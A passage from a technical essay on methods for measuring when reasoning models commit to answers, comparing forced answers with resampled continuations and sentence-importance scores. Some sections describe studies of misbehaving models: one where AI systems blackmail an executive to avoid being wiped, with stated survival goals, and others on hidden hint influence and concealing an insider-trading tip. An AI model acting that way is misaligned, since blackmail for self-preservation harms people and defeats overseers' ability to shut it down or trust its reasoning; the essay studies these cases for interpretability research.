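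To run the test on a trace, a researcher would take prefixes from early, middle and late in the reasoning, use several suffixes at each, and either read the answer probabilities directly or draw many answers per suffix. A few controls would be needed:

- **Repeats of the same suffix.** Two finite samples never match exactly, even when they come from the same distribution. Splitting one suffix's answers into two halves shows how much apparent difference is noise.
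- **The question without a trace.** If a suffix draws out 0 or D before any reasoning, a 0 or D later on may be that suffix's default.
- **A planted answer.** As in the guessing game, the researcher writes a known answer into the text and checks that every suffix recovers it.
- **A limit on written working.** *Thinking Inertia* (2026) finds that models often write out some inference before answering even with their thinking mode turned off, most of all on open-ended questions. One suffix might leave more room for this than another.

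The strongest support for Mo and colleagues would be a narrow distribution of answers for each suffix, with each distribution centred on a different answer. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a similar result for models that selected genes from identical experimental data using two similar prompts. Each prompt gave very stable results when repeated, but the results differed between prompts. According to the paper, the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference in results may come from the difference in instructions.

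That complication would affect suffixes too. If the model has just computed 340, one suffix may elicit that number and another a guess at the final answer. The model would then hold a definite intermediate result even though the suffixes elicited different numbers. If every suffix gives 391, each may have triggered the same quick addition of 340 and 51. Agreement across wordings therefore makes it more likely that the model already held an answer, but doesn't establish it.

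Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid collecting forced answers. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct simple yes-or-no tasks, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write a few lines before its verdict. At each token they computed

δ = log p(yes wording) − log p(no wording),

where each p is the probability that the model would continue with that wording at once. They counted the model as committed from the first point where δ favoured its eventual verdict by at least 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence, and never switched sides afterwards. In the main tasks this came, on average, 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict was readable in the text. It also happened on answers that turned out wrong, so δ tracks what the model will say rather than what is true.

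This is decent evidence that a preference can exist before the answer appears, at least in short, highly structured replies. But the measure depends on the chosen wording, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly decline to call it a belief independent of wording. It also depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of two continuations, both of which may be very unlikely. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of writing the yes wording next and a one-in-ten-million chance of writing the no wording, δ would be 2.3, above the threshold.

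### Answers copied from the trace

The fall in disagreement from 54% to 16% could reflect the model gradually settling on an answer. It could also occur because the model has often written its answer down by the final third of a trace, and both suffixes prompt it to repeat that text.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested how strongly models rely on such text. He took worked solutions to grade-school word problems that ended in a line such as "The answer is 24", and changed the working, the last line or both. These are the percentages of correct answers when a model read the solution and then answered:

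| Model | Working | Correct last line | Wrong last line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Correct | 100 | 40 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Wrong | 95 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 100 | 35 |
| Qwen3-8B | Wrong | 99 | 5 |

Wrong working made almost no difference when the last line was correct, and correct working helped in only a minority of cases when the last line was wrong. The models behaved similarly with their own writing. When Qwen 2.5-3B read solutions it had generated, with the last line changed to a wrong one, it followed that line 69% of the time.

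If a trace states its answer near the end, that confounds any experiment that damages part of the trace to find out which part matters. When Garcia corrupted the last third of the solutions, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. When the answer line was removed beforehand, it fell by 4. The larger drop therefore mainly reflects where the answer is written rather than the importance of the final reasoning steps.

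The effect depends on model size. In a related test, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong last line every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B 1% of the time. Larger models may be better at detecting that the line contradicts the working, or that they would not have generated it. So Garcia's result may not hold for the largest current models. It applies to Mo and colleagues' experiment because Garcia tested both models they used. The DeepSeek model followed the wrong line 98% of the time and Qwen3-8B 73%.

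The results differ when models generate their own solutions. Garcia had two Qwen models write solutions to 200 problems and forced an answer after each step. Qwen 2.5-3B already gave the right answer after the first step on only 3.5% of the problems it eventually got right, and Qwen 2.5-7B did so on 4.1%. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 2% after one step to 14% after two and 27% after three, and reached 56% with the full solution. This fits the results for numeric problems in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, where the forced answer usually changed along the way.

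These models therefore needed their working to reach an answer, but once an answer was in the text, they mostly relied on that answer. Garcia's measure counts only correct answers, so it can't detect a model that settles on a wrong answer at the first step and keeps it. The results also come from small models on problems they could rarely solve without working.

If the trace contains 391, the model has 391 available in its working memory, and a forced answer of 391 accurately reflects that, even if the model copied it. But the answer tells a researcher nothing that the text didn't already reveal. One remedy is to cut the trace before the first sentence that states the answer. Shkolnikov did this in a separate experiment on whether models would conceal an insider trading tip, where about 87% of the reasoning traces stated the eventual answer before he took his reading. After the cuts, he still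 found a large difference between models given a tactic for concealment and models given only a motive. Nobody has reported Mo and colleagues' wording comparison with this correction.

### Measuring a cue against no cue

An answer suffix is one kind of cue, a piece of text that a researcher adds to influence what the model writes next. To know what a cue did, we need to know what would have happened without it.

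*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) shows why a late rise in an answer's probability can be hard to interpret. The researchers gave a reasoning model misleading cues and tracked the probability of the wrong answer that the cues suggested. That probability typically reached 0.5 about a third of the way through the trace when the cue was false evidence, and 72% of the way through when the cue simply stated the wrong answer. The second kind of cue might take longer to work, but models also tend to become confident late in a trace without any cue. The paper notes that without matching cue-free traces, the researchers can't tell how much of the late rise comes from the model's usual tendency to settle on an answer.

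Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, build that comparison into their method. They take a prefix s, add a cue q, let the model continue several times, and record V_q(s), the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. They do the same from the identical prefix with nothing added, which gives V(s). The effect of the cue is

ΔV_q(s) = V_q(s) − V(s).

If 6 of 8 continuations of the multiplication reach 391 with "Wait, is that correct?" added and 4 of 8 reach it without the addition, ΔV is 0.25. Both sets start from the same text, so the difference can't come from one trace already being more likely to reach 391 than another.

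They applied this to incorrect traces by models from two families, cutting the traces at points between 20% and 90% of their length. One cue told the model to check its work, another gave a relevant hint without the answer, and a control cue gave a hint meant for an unrelated problem. Where the model had little chance of recovering by itself, the unrelated hint made little difference, the instruction to check helped modestly, and the relevant hint helped much more. Since the unrelated hint also interrupted the text, most of the relevant hint's benefit came from its content rather than from the interruption.

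Lee and colleagues studied words like "wait" that the model wrote by itself. They compared continuations that kept the word with continuations from just before it in which they banned nine such expressions. This comparison isolates the effect of the word less well, because the ban applies to all nine expressions throughout the rest of the trace.

Eight continuations per condition also give only a rough estimate for any single prefix. When the true success rate is near one half, chance will often produce a difference of 0.25 between conditions, so the method is more reliable for averages over many prefixes. Eight attempts can also miss rare successes. The researchers drew more continuations from 76 prefixes that had produced no correct answer in eight attempts, and 28 of those prefixes produced at least one correct answer by the 64th attempt.

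ΔV counts only correct answers, so a cue that moves the model from one wrong answer, 381, to another, 371, has no measured effect. Comparing the full distributions of answers with and without the cue would be a better way to study what the model currently thinks. This is straightforward for a hint placed before a fixed suffix, because the suffix forces an answer in both conditions. It is harder for the suffix itself, because without it the model keeps reasoning instead of answering at the prefix, and any answer it reaches depends on the text it writes in between.

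## What does resampling the rest of the reasoning measure?

Resampling makes that later text part of the measurement. Let Xᵢ be the question plus the first i steps of a trace. Then

Rᵢ(a) = p(final answer is a | Xᵢ)

is the probability that a continuation sampled from that point ends in answer a. (In the definition of Fᵢ, the letter R stood for steps of the trace. From here on it always means this probability.) If Rᵢ(391) is 0.8 at the end of the multiplication plan, four in five continuations will reach 391.

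*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracks this probability for the correct answer only and calls it the potential. The paper compares it to the value function in reinforcement learning, which estimates future reward from a given state.

Rᵢ depends on the sampling settings as well as on the text. When Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 in four models, the distributions became broader and settled later. The token limit also matters, so Bachmann and colleagues subtract the prefix's length from it. Otherwise, a late prefix could look better just because the model had more tokens in total.

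### Sampling error and cost

The estimate of Rᵢ(a) is the share of N continuations that end in a. If the true probability is p, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / N),

which is largest at p = 0.5. With 100 continuations it is then 5 percentage points, so a measured 50% is compatible with anything from about 40% to 60%.

| Study | Continuations | Standard error at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues | 16 per prefix | 12.5 points |
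| Bigelow and colleagues | 30 per alternative token | 9.1 points |
| Bogdan and colleagues | 100 per sentence | 5.0 points |
| Bachmann and colleagues | 128 per prefix | 4.4 points |

The change from one step to the next is harder to measure than either value, because it combines the errors of both estimates. With 100 continuations at each step, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points.

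Sampling noise inflates any summary that adds up changes. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues take a reading every 16 tokens and sum the shifts between readings to measure a trace's total movement. If a model stays evenly split between two answers throughout, the noise from sampling 16 continuations adds about 0.14 to that total at every reading, on a scale where a complete switch counts as 1. The researchers found that the models with the shortest traces had broad distributions and a lot of movement. Some of that movement is probably noise, since broad distributions produce the most noise.

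Resampling also takes a lot of compute. Longer traces have more points to resample from and longer continuations, so doubling the length of a trace roughly quadruples the number of tokens. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied average 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Drawing 100 continuations per sentence means about 14,400 continuations for one trace. If these are half as long as the trace on average, the model generates about 30 million tokens. The same number of ten-token forced answers would take about 144,000 tokens.

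Resampling takes less compute when the question is about a kind of sentence rather than a single trace. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate, generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, and resampled only once from each sentence. One continuation gives almost no evidence about one sentence's effect, so they grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters and averaged over the continuations in each. For one résumé, writing "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points, while for another, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9.

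### Why Rᵢ can't drift

Suppose the model has written i steps and is about to write the next one, s. Each possible s has some probability and leads to a new prefix with its own value of Rᵢ₊₁(a). Every continuation has to begin with one of these steps, so

Rᵢ(a) = Σ p(s | Xᵢ) × p(final answer is a | Xᵢ, s)
= Σ p(s | Xᵢ) × Rᵢ₊₁(a)
= E[Rᵢ₊₁(a) | Xᵢ],

where the sums run over every possible next step. Averaged over the steps the model might write, the next value equals the current one. A sequence with this property is a martingale, which *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) describes as a model of a fair game: whatever has happened so far, a player's expected holdings after the next round are what the player holds now.

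In the multiplication, suppose Rᵢ(391) is 0.8 when the model is about to compute 17 × 3. With probability 0.9 it writes 51, and Rᵢ₊₁(391) rises to 0.88. With probability 0.1 it writes 41, and the value drops to 0.08. The average is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.8. Given only the prefix, the expected change is zero, because the current value already accounts for the possible mistakes.

The identity requires that the model writes the trace and the continuations with the same settings. It has some useful consequences:

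- Averaged over freshly sampled traces, the resampled accuracy is the same at every step. If it rises or falls by more than the sampling error, something is wrong with the experiment.
- Once Rᵢ(391) reaches 0.95, the chance that it will later fall to 0.5 or below is at most 10%.
- The total movement has a budget. The changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to R₀(1 − R₀), which is 0.25 for a question the model answers correctly half the time. Spread over 144 sentences, that allows a typical change of only about 4 points per sentence.

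A typical change of 4 points is smaller than the 7-point error in the difference between two sets of 100 continuations. So unless a few sentences account for most of the movement, resampling at this scale can't identify which individual sentences matter.

For forced answers, however, no rule of probability requires Fᵢ to equal the average of Fᵢ₊₁, because the model doesn't write the suffix when it moves from one step to the next. In Garcia's experiment, Qwen 2.5-3B's forced accuracy climbed step by step to 56%, whereas resampled accuracy on the same traces would have averaged about 56% from the start.

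The Doob decomposition splits any sequence of this kind into a martingale and a predictable trend. The trend is zero for Rᵢ, but it can account for most of the movement in Fᵢ, as it seems to in Garcia's data.

Statisticians treat the same property as a requirement of rational belief: before seeing new evidence, a person should expect their later belief to equal their present one on average. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses violations of this property to measure belief entrenchment in language models, where a model's earlier view predicts the direction of its update. Rᵢ can't be used for such a test because it has the property by definition, however badly the model reasons.

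### Traces chosen for how they end

The martingale property applies to traces as the model produces them. It fails if a researcher keeps only the traces that ended in a particular answer. By Bayes' rule, a step that makes answer a more likely is over-represented among the traces that end in a, and the expected next value becomes

E[Rᵢ₊₁(a) | Xᵢ, trace ends in a] = Rᵢ(a) + Var(Rᵢ₊₁(a)) / Rᵢ(a),

where Var is the variance of the next value over the steps the model might write. The variance is never negative, so the average can only rise. In the multiplication, it goes from 0.80 to 0.87 among traces that end in 391, and to 0.51 among those that don't. Both movements come entirely from sorting the traces by their endings.

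Bachmann and colleagues prove this for correct traces and describe the result as evidence accumulation. They were surprised that the potential often falls partway through a single correct trace. On AIME 2024, it kept rising in only 15–45% of correct traces, depending on the model. Their theoretical result is about an average over traces, so it allows the potential of a single trace to fall any number of times before recovering. They are therefore wrong to say that this finding goes against it.

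The points where the potential changes help show what Rᵢ measures. In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B tries a standard inequality that doesn't solve the problem. The potential drops sharply because many continuations from that point stick with the inequality, although this trace abandons it and ends correctly. In a trace by a smaller Qwen model, setting up and solving most of a system of equations barely raises the potential, while substituting the result into an earlier equation raises it a lot, even though a person would find the first part harder. Rᵢ rises when the model gets past something it often gets wrong, so a step it always performs correctly leaves Rᵢ unchanged even if the answer depends on it. For example, if the model always adds 340 and 51 correctly, writing 391 doesn't change Rᵢ(391).

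In some correct traces, the potential stays near zero until it spikes at the very end. Bachmann and colleagues attribute nearly all of these spikes to lucky guesses. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B outputs a correct answer along with text saying that its reasoning doesn't support that answer.

Selecting which prefixes to resample doesn't bias the result if the selection uses only the text up to the prefix. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) measures how often a model loses a correct answer by reasoning further. It finds the first checkpoint within 2,048 tokens at which a trace has the right answer, regardless of how the trace ended, and samples four new continuations from each of the 379 starting points this gave. Selecting only traces that were right early and wrong at the end would have inflated the measured rate of loss.

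### Forking tokens

In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues studied sudden changes in the outcome token by token. They had GPT-3.5, which predates current reasoning models, write one step-by-step answer to each question, always taking the most likely token. At each position, they tried up to ten tokens that each had a probability of at least 5%. They sampled 30 continuations from each of these tokens and used a second model to extract the final answers.

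Resampling the rest of the reasoning after each candidate token w at each position t gives an outcome distribution, oₜ,w. Averaging these distributions over w, weighted by each token's probability, gives oₜ, the outcome distribution before the model chooses a token at t. Since oₜ,w is the resampled distribution just after a token and oₜ is the one just before it, this averaging is the martingale identity again. A forking token is one where a different choice leads to a very different outcome distribution.

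One question required the model to identify an actress from her date of birth. Until the 34th token, the most common outcome was the correct answer, Robin Tunney. Then the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", and nearly all continuations ended in that wrong answer. One of the less obvious forks came in a word problem about electricity use, where the most likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

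Bigelow and colleagues tested for abrupt changes in 30 questions per task. They found at least one in 63% of questions about joining the last letters of names, 43% of general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, 27% of grade-school maths problems, and none of the questions about tracking coin flips. They also estimated the chance that the model could write a whole answer without drawing a token that drastically changes the outcome distribution. For a question with two possible answers, their threshold amounts to a shift of about 42 percentage points. The average chance was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. It was 20% for the coin flips, so the model could often have drawn a token that drastically changed the outcome distribution, even though the answers it wrote showed no abrupt changes.

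The paper suggests that unexpected forks indicate the model hasn't planned its answer and settles the outcome as it writes. That is plausible for the bracket, but the claim covers only short answers from one older model. Because the model always took the most likely token in the original answer, that answer is not a random sample of its behaviour, so the outcome distribution can drift over the course of the answer.

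### How much one sentence matters

To measure the effect of a sentence sᵢ, Bogdan and colleagues compare 100 continuations that keep the sentence with 100 that start just before it, where the model writes some other sentence tᵢ in its place. If A and A′ are the final answers in the two sets, the **counterfactual importance** of the sentence is

importance(sᵢ) = KL[ p(A′ | tᵢ ≉ sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ].

The sign ≉ means the two sentences differ in meaning. "Counterfactual" here refers to what the model might have written instead, which is a looser sense than Judea Pearl gave the word in his theory of causation.

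The condition tᵢ ≉ sᵢ keeps only the replacements that differ from the original sentence. Without it, a sentence that the model almost always writes would seem unimportant, since the model would usually write it again. In the multiplication, the model writes 17 × 3 = 51 nine times out of ten. The probability is 0.8 before that sentence and 0.88 after it, so the divergence between the two distributions is 0.03. If the first distribution includes only the continuations that begin differently, its probability falls to 0.08 and the divergence rises to 1.68.

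The filter compares sentences using an embedding model, which turns them into vectors. It counts two sentences as different in meaning if their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely the vectors point in the same direction, is below 0.8. This threshold is the median in the data, so about half of all replacements pass. An embedding model may well rate "17 × 3 = 51" and "17 × 3 = 41" as nearly identical, in which case the filter would discard the one replacement that matters. The filter also leaves few samples for predictable sentences. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning, and in this example only about ten in a hundred would.

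They applied the measure to ten hard maths questions that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answers correctly 25–75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect trace per question. Sentences that make a plan or express doubt had higher importance than sentences that compute or recall facts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern. The problem with near-identical calculations could explain part of the difference, because the replacement for a computation is often the same computation with a different number.

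One question asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts from four binary digits for each base-16 digit, which gives 20, but the first 6 needs only three, so the answer is 19. The resampled accuracy falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. The model has not computed anything new at that point, but accuracy rises because most continuations that follow this plan end in 19. The jump does not appear in the forced answers.

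The same approach can measure how a sentence affects later ones. On a problem about counting digits in page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made the model 32 percentage points more likely to go through its steps again later.

### Sentences that come back

If a researcher removes the plan to split 17 × 23, the model may write the same plan again two sentences later. The answer then stays the same, so the plan appears to have had no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore measure **resilience**, the number of times they have to remove a sentence's content before the model stops writing it again.

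The researcher resamples from the sentence, then looks through the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the similarity is above a threshold, the idea has survived, so the researcher adds one to the count and resamples from that new sentence. This repeats until no close match appears or the count reaches a set limit.

They then compute importance using only the continuations in which the content never returns:

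importance++(sᵢ) = KL[ p(A′ | tⱼ ≉ sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ].

Macar and colleagues' main test was the blackmail scenario, in which an AI system working for a company reads in its email that an executive will wipe it at five o'clock and that the same executive is having an affair. They took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. The original importance measure gave similar scores to all kinds of sentences, but sentences that form a plan stood out under the new measure. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 100 continuations. These statements were also the easiest to remove and disappeared after about one to four attempts.

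The result for plans is weaker than it looks, because removing every plan to threaten the executive comes close to removing the blackmail itself. The result for survival statements doesn't have this problem, because a model can blackmail someone without writing about its own survival. Macar and colleagues call it a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation plays a role. A model could have a goal that influences its choice without stating it, and deleting the statement would leave the goal in place.

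### Moving a hinted trace to a prompt without the hint

Resampling can also help track an influence that the text never mentions. Macar and colleagues describe **transplant resampling**, in which the model writes a reasoning trace under one prompt and continues it under another.

In one experiment, researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked a reasoning trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace after each sentence in turn, placed the part before the cut under the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. Because the hint was gone, it could affect the answer only through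 the sentences it had helped to produce.

The model chose the hinted answer more often as it received more of the hinted trace. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the effects accumulate. They contrast it with post-hoc reasoning, where the conclusion comes before the reasoning.

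However, all 40 traces were chosen because they ended in the hinted answer, and traces chosen for ending in a given answer tend to move towards it anyway. Traces written without a hint that happened to end in the same wrong answer would also have shown a rise. Without a comparison between the two groups, it is unclear how much of the rise is due to the hint. Across all the generated traces, not just these 40, the word "Wait" was 30% less common when the prompt contained a hint, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to reconsider.

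### Resampling as ground truth

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues explain why what a model did next in a single trace is a bad label for tools that predict its behaviour from a partial trace. Suppose a model is about to name a random number from 1 to 100, and the tool has to predict whether it will be 50 or lower. The same prefix could lead to 10, 37 or 86. If the model picks a number in that range 70% of the time, a tool that correctly detects this preference will still be marked wrong in 30% of cases.

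They label prefixes by resampling instead. In one task, the tool predicts whether Qwen3-32B is about to stop reasoning. For each prefix, they sample 50 continuations. The label is "yes" if the model closes its thinking section between 20 and 60 tokens later in at least 45 of them, and "no" if it takes more than 200 tokens, or never stops, in at least 45. They discard all other prefixes. If the true probability of closing in the 20-to-60-token window is 0.5, a prefix will almost never be labeled "yes". If it is 0.8, the prefix will be labeled "yes" about 5% of the time.

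Resampling every example would take too much compute, so they use it only for the data on which they tune and test the tools. For training, they use some prefixes that end shortly before the point where a trace is known to have stopped, and others that end at least 300 tokens before it. These labels are noisy because each comes from a single trace.

Even one extra continuation can help when the aim is to judge an answer rather than label a prefix. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a finished trace partway through and has the model regenerate the rest. The original answer comes back more often when it is correct, so the method gives more weight to answers that reappear. The chance of a repeat from a given prefix is Σ Rᵢ(a)², which is high whenever most continuations agree, even on a wrong answer.

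The 45-of-50 rule also limits the resulting tests, because it keeps the prefixes from which nearly every continuation does the same thing and removes those from which the model could go either way. A tool could score perfectly and still make a confident prediction for a prefix whose continuations are evenly split.

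## Why do forced and resampled answers differ?

Forced answers and resampling can rank the same two sentences in opposite order. Suppose the model is multiplying 17 × 23 and writes its plan to split the product, then a sentence that carries out the plan: 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 3 is 51, and together they make 391. The table gives invented values for Rᵢ(391), the chance that a continuation ends in 391, and Fᵢ(391), the chance that the model gives 391 if it has to answer immediately.

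| Point in the trace | Rᵢ(391) | Fᵢ(391) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| After the plan | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| After the computation | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Before the plan, the model could still choose a worse approach, such as rounding 23 to 25 and trying to correct for it later. If it chooses the split half the time, the other approaches must succeed 22% of the time, because 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.60. Once the split is in the text, the model nearly always goes on to reach the correct answer. The plan hardly improves forced answers, because it contains no products and this model can't work them out within a short suffix.

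The computation has the opposite effect. It puts 391 in the text, so the forced answer changes sharply. But the model was going to write that sentence anyway, so the chance that its final answer is 391 doesn't change.

To score a sentence, take the KL divergence of the answer distribution before it relative to the one after it, counting every answer other than 391 as a single wrong answer. For the plan under resampling, this is

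0.60 × log(0.60 / 0.98) + 0.40 × log(0.40 / 0.02) ≈ 0.90.

The other scores follow in the same way. They are in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.

| Sentence | Resampling | Forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Computation | 0 | 1.85 |

Both rankings are valid. The plan made the right answer likely, but it is safe to stop the model only after the computation. In a real experiment, the plan's forced-answer score of 0.001 would be undetectable, because two sets of 100 answers drawn from the same pair of probabilities differ by about 0.01 on average.

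The difference between the two readings also has an exact meaning. At the end of the trace, the forced answer is simply the final answer, so Fᵢ and Rᵢ must meet there. Rᵢ is already the average of where they will meet, which gives

Rᵢ(a) − Fᵢ(a) = E[F_end(a) − Fᵢ(a) | Xᵢ].

The gap is therefore the average change that the rest of the trace will make to the forced answer's probability. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* derives this for the correct answer, where the gap is also the accuracy the model gains by continuing instead of stopping. In the multiplication, the gap is 0.32 before the plan, 0.68 after it and 0.01 after the computation. The plan makes the computation almost certain to happen, so Rᵢ reflects the computation's benefit one sentence before Fᵢ does.

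### The same reversal in real traces

Bogdan and colleagues applied both methods to the same 20 traces, which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote on ten hard problems from the MATH dataset. At each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations and 100 forced answers, using a suffix that begins "Therefore, the final answer is" to force the answers.

Sentences that compute something scored highest on average with forced answers, but with resampling they scored lower than plans and expressions of doubt, which include backtracking.

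They suggest that the answers differ because earlier sentences may predetermine a computation, as the invented numbers illustrate, and their data offer some support for this. When they resampled from a sentence that did a computation, the model tended to write something with much the same meaning. When they resampled from a sentence that stated a plan or a doubt, it more often wrote something different.

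In the problem about the binary digits of 66666, resampled accuracy jumps at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert to decimal, but forced answers don't show this jump. The model doesn't have the decimal value, 419,430, until about sentence 32, and it doesn't reach the correct answer, 19 digits, until about sentence 41. If forced to answer right after sentence 13, it would have to do all of that work within the suffix, and the only candidate answer in the text so far is 20, which is wrong.

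This is a small study. The 20 traces contain nearly 2,900 sentences, but they come from ten problems and one model. The Llama model that gave the same ordering under resampling worked on the same ten problems. The results also depend on which problems are chosen. If a model always solves a problem, Rᵢ stays close to 1 throughout, so no sentence can score well under resampling, however much the forced answer improves.

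The resampling score also compares a sentence only with replacements that differ from it in meaning, while the forced-answer score has no such filter. In the multiplication, the filter would lower the "before" value for the plan from 0.60 to 0.22, which would raise its score from 0.90 to 2.53. Part of the reversal could therefore come from the filter rather than from the way the model answers. Bogdan and colleagues also compute an unfiltered resampling score, which would be a fairer comparison with forced answers. Its relation to the filtered score varies a lot between types of sentence.

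However, the study leaves out every sentence after the point where more than 98% of continuations give the same answer, which probably lowers the measured disagreement. The methods should disagree most on those sentences, because the outcome is settled but the model may not yet have written down the numbers it needs.

Bogdan and colleagues consider resampling an improvement on forcing answers. I think the evidence supports this for finding the sentences that steer a trace, but that doesn't mean the forced-answer scores are mistaken.

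### Where the two methods agree

Forced and resampled answers both change after a step that could have come out differently. If the model writes 17 × 3 = 41, most continuations end in 381, and the forced answer is also 381.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) uses this overlap. In one kind of reinforcement learning, developers branch a trace partway through and compare how the branches end, but they can run only a few branches per trace. The paper proposes branching where the forced answer shifts most. To test this, the researchers cut traces from four models at up to 128 line breaks per trace and drew 16 continuations from each cut. They then checked how well ten chosen cuts could reconstruct the whole curve of success rates.

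In one trace by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, cutting at the ten largest shifts in the forced answer captured changes in the success rate totalling 1.56, while ten cuts chosen by the model's uncertainty about its next tokens captured 0.44. On average, though, the forced-answer method and a related one that uses activations had little advantage over GPT-5.5, which chose cuts by reading the trace. Their errors were only one or two per cent lower than GPT-5.5's on a set of graduate-level science questions, and GPT-5.5 did as well as they did on competition maths.

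The paper states that the forced and resampled values are not equal, and measures how closely one follows the other. With sixteen continuations per cut, the resampled values are also a rough standard for comparison. Shifts in the forced answer seem to be a low-compute way to find places worth resampling, and the method needs them only for that.

### Settled answers that continuations leave

In the multiplication, Fᵢ starts far below Rᵢ and catches up. Fᵢ can also be higher than Rᵢ, when the forced answer is right but the model is likely to end with a wrong one.

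Mo and colleagues found traces in which the model gave the same answer many times in a row and then dropped it. But a finished trace is a single sample, so it can't show whether the model would have dropped the answer in most continuations from that point.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* examines 379 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave the right answer when forced. When the model continued from each point four times, 96.4% of the continuations also ended correctly. All four were correct at 348 of the points, and none were correct at three.

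A smaller experiment sampled eight new continuations from each of 12 points in traces that had originally ended in a wrong answer. At two of these points, both after 512 tokens of reasoning, the forced answer was right and none of the eight continuations was. With only eight samples, the true success rate at each point could still be as high as about 32%. An earlier run had sampled 16 forced answers at each of these two points, and 81% were right at one and 56% at the other. The model was therefore close to evenly divided at the second point, and looking only at its most likely answer made it seem more settled than it was.

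The researchers also made forced and resampled answers differ by inserting a sentence at 90 of the 379 points. The sentence claimed that the model had made an error and gave a specific wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was right only 32% of the time and repeated the wrong answer 64% of the time. The insertion hardly changed the resampled continuations, 93.6% of which ended correctly, compared with 94.4% without it. The inserted sentence would therefore be among the most important in the trace when measured by forced answers, but would barely matter when measured by resampling.

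After a vaguer insertion, with only a statement that there was a mistake and the solution needed redoing, 92% of forced answers were still right. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the wrong answer at the end of the text rather than from the expression of doubt. This fits Garcia's finding that smaller models often copy the last answer they read. If they can continue reasoning, they have a chance to check that answer.

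### Forecasts change less than sums

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compares the two readings on questions about future events, such as where a court hearing will take place. The prompts usually include news articles. For each question, the researchers drew ten answers from a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model with an empty thinking section, which forced it to answer at once, and ten after it had reasoned freely. This compares F₀ with R₀, so it doesn't cover the middle of a trace.

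The 67% match between the forced answer and the most common free answer comes from 302 test questions. The match was 64% and 56% on two sets of questions from another source. Reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 percentage points.

The paper's data on an 8-billion-parameter model in the same family give a rough guide to how often free answers agree. On average, 66% of that model's free answers to a question fell into the most common group at the lowest temperature, and 30% at the highest. If the larger model is similar, a forced answer predicts the usual outcome about as well as another complete run of reasoning would. But the larger model may well be more consistent, which would make 67% less remarkable.

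When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time, led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time, and led to a different wrong answer in the remaining quarter or so. Reasoning can therefore change many answers while leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

The model also states its confidence as a probability, which was nearly the same with and without reasoning. Across the test questions, the two sets of probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.90 and showed no systematic shift. I would not put much weight on this as evidence that the model decides early. In the 8-billion-parameter model, stated confidence stayed near 50% at every temperature, even as agreement among the answers fell by more than half, so it might also fail to reflect changes that reasoning makes.

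Reasoning adds little here because a model making a forecast more often lacks evidence, such as a news article it hasn't read, and it can't produce that evidence by writing. Reasoning helps much more on numeric maths problems, where Qwen3-4B loses about 60 percentage points if it answers without reasoning. A question like "what is 17 × 23?" contains everything needed to answer it, so a model that can't do the multiplication at once can write out the intermediate results it lacks.

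The 8-billion-parameter forecaster was right 86–94% of the time when the articles in the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 26–33% of the time when they didn't. The model may be able to find a plausible name in an article without writing out any steps.

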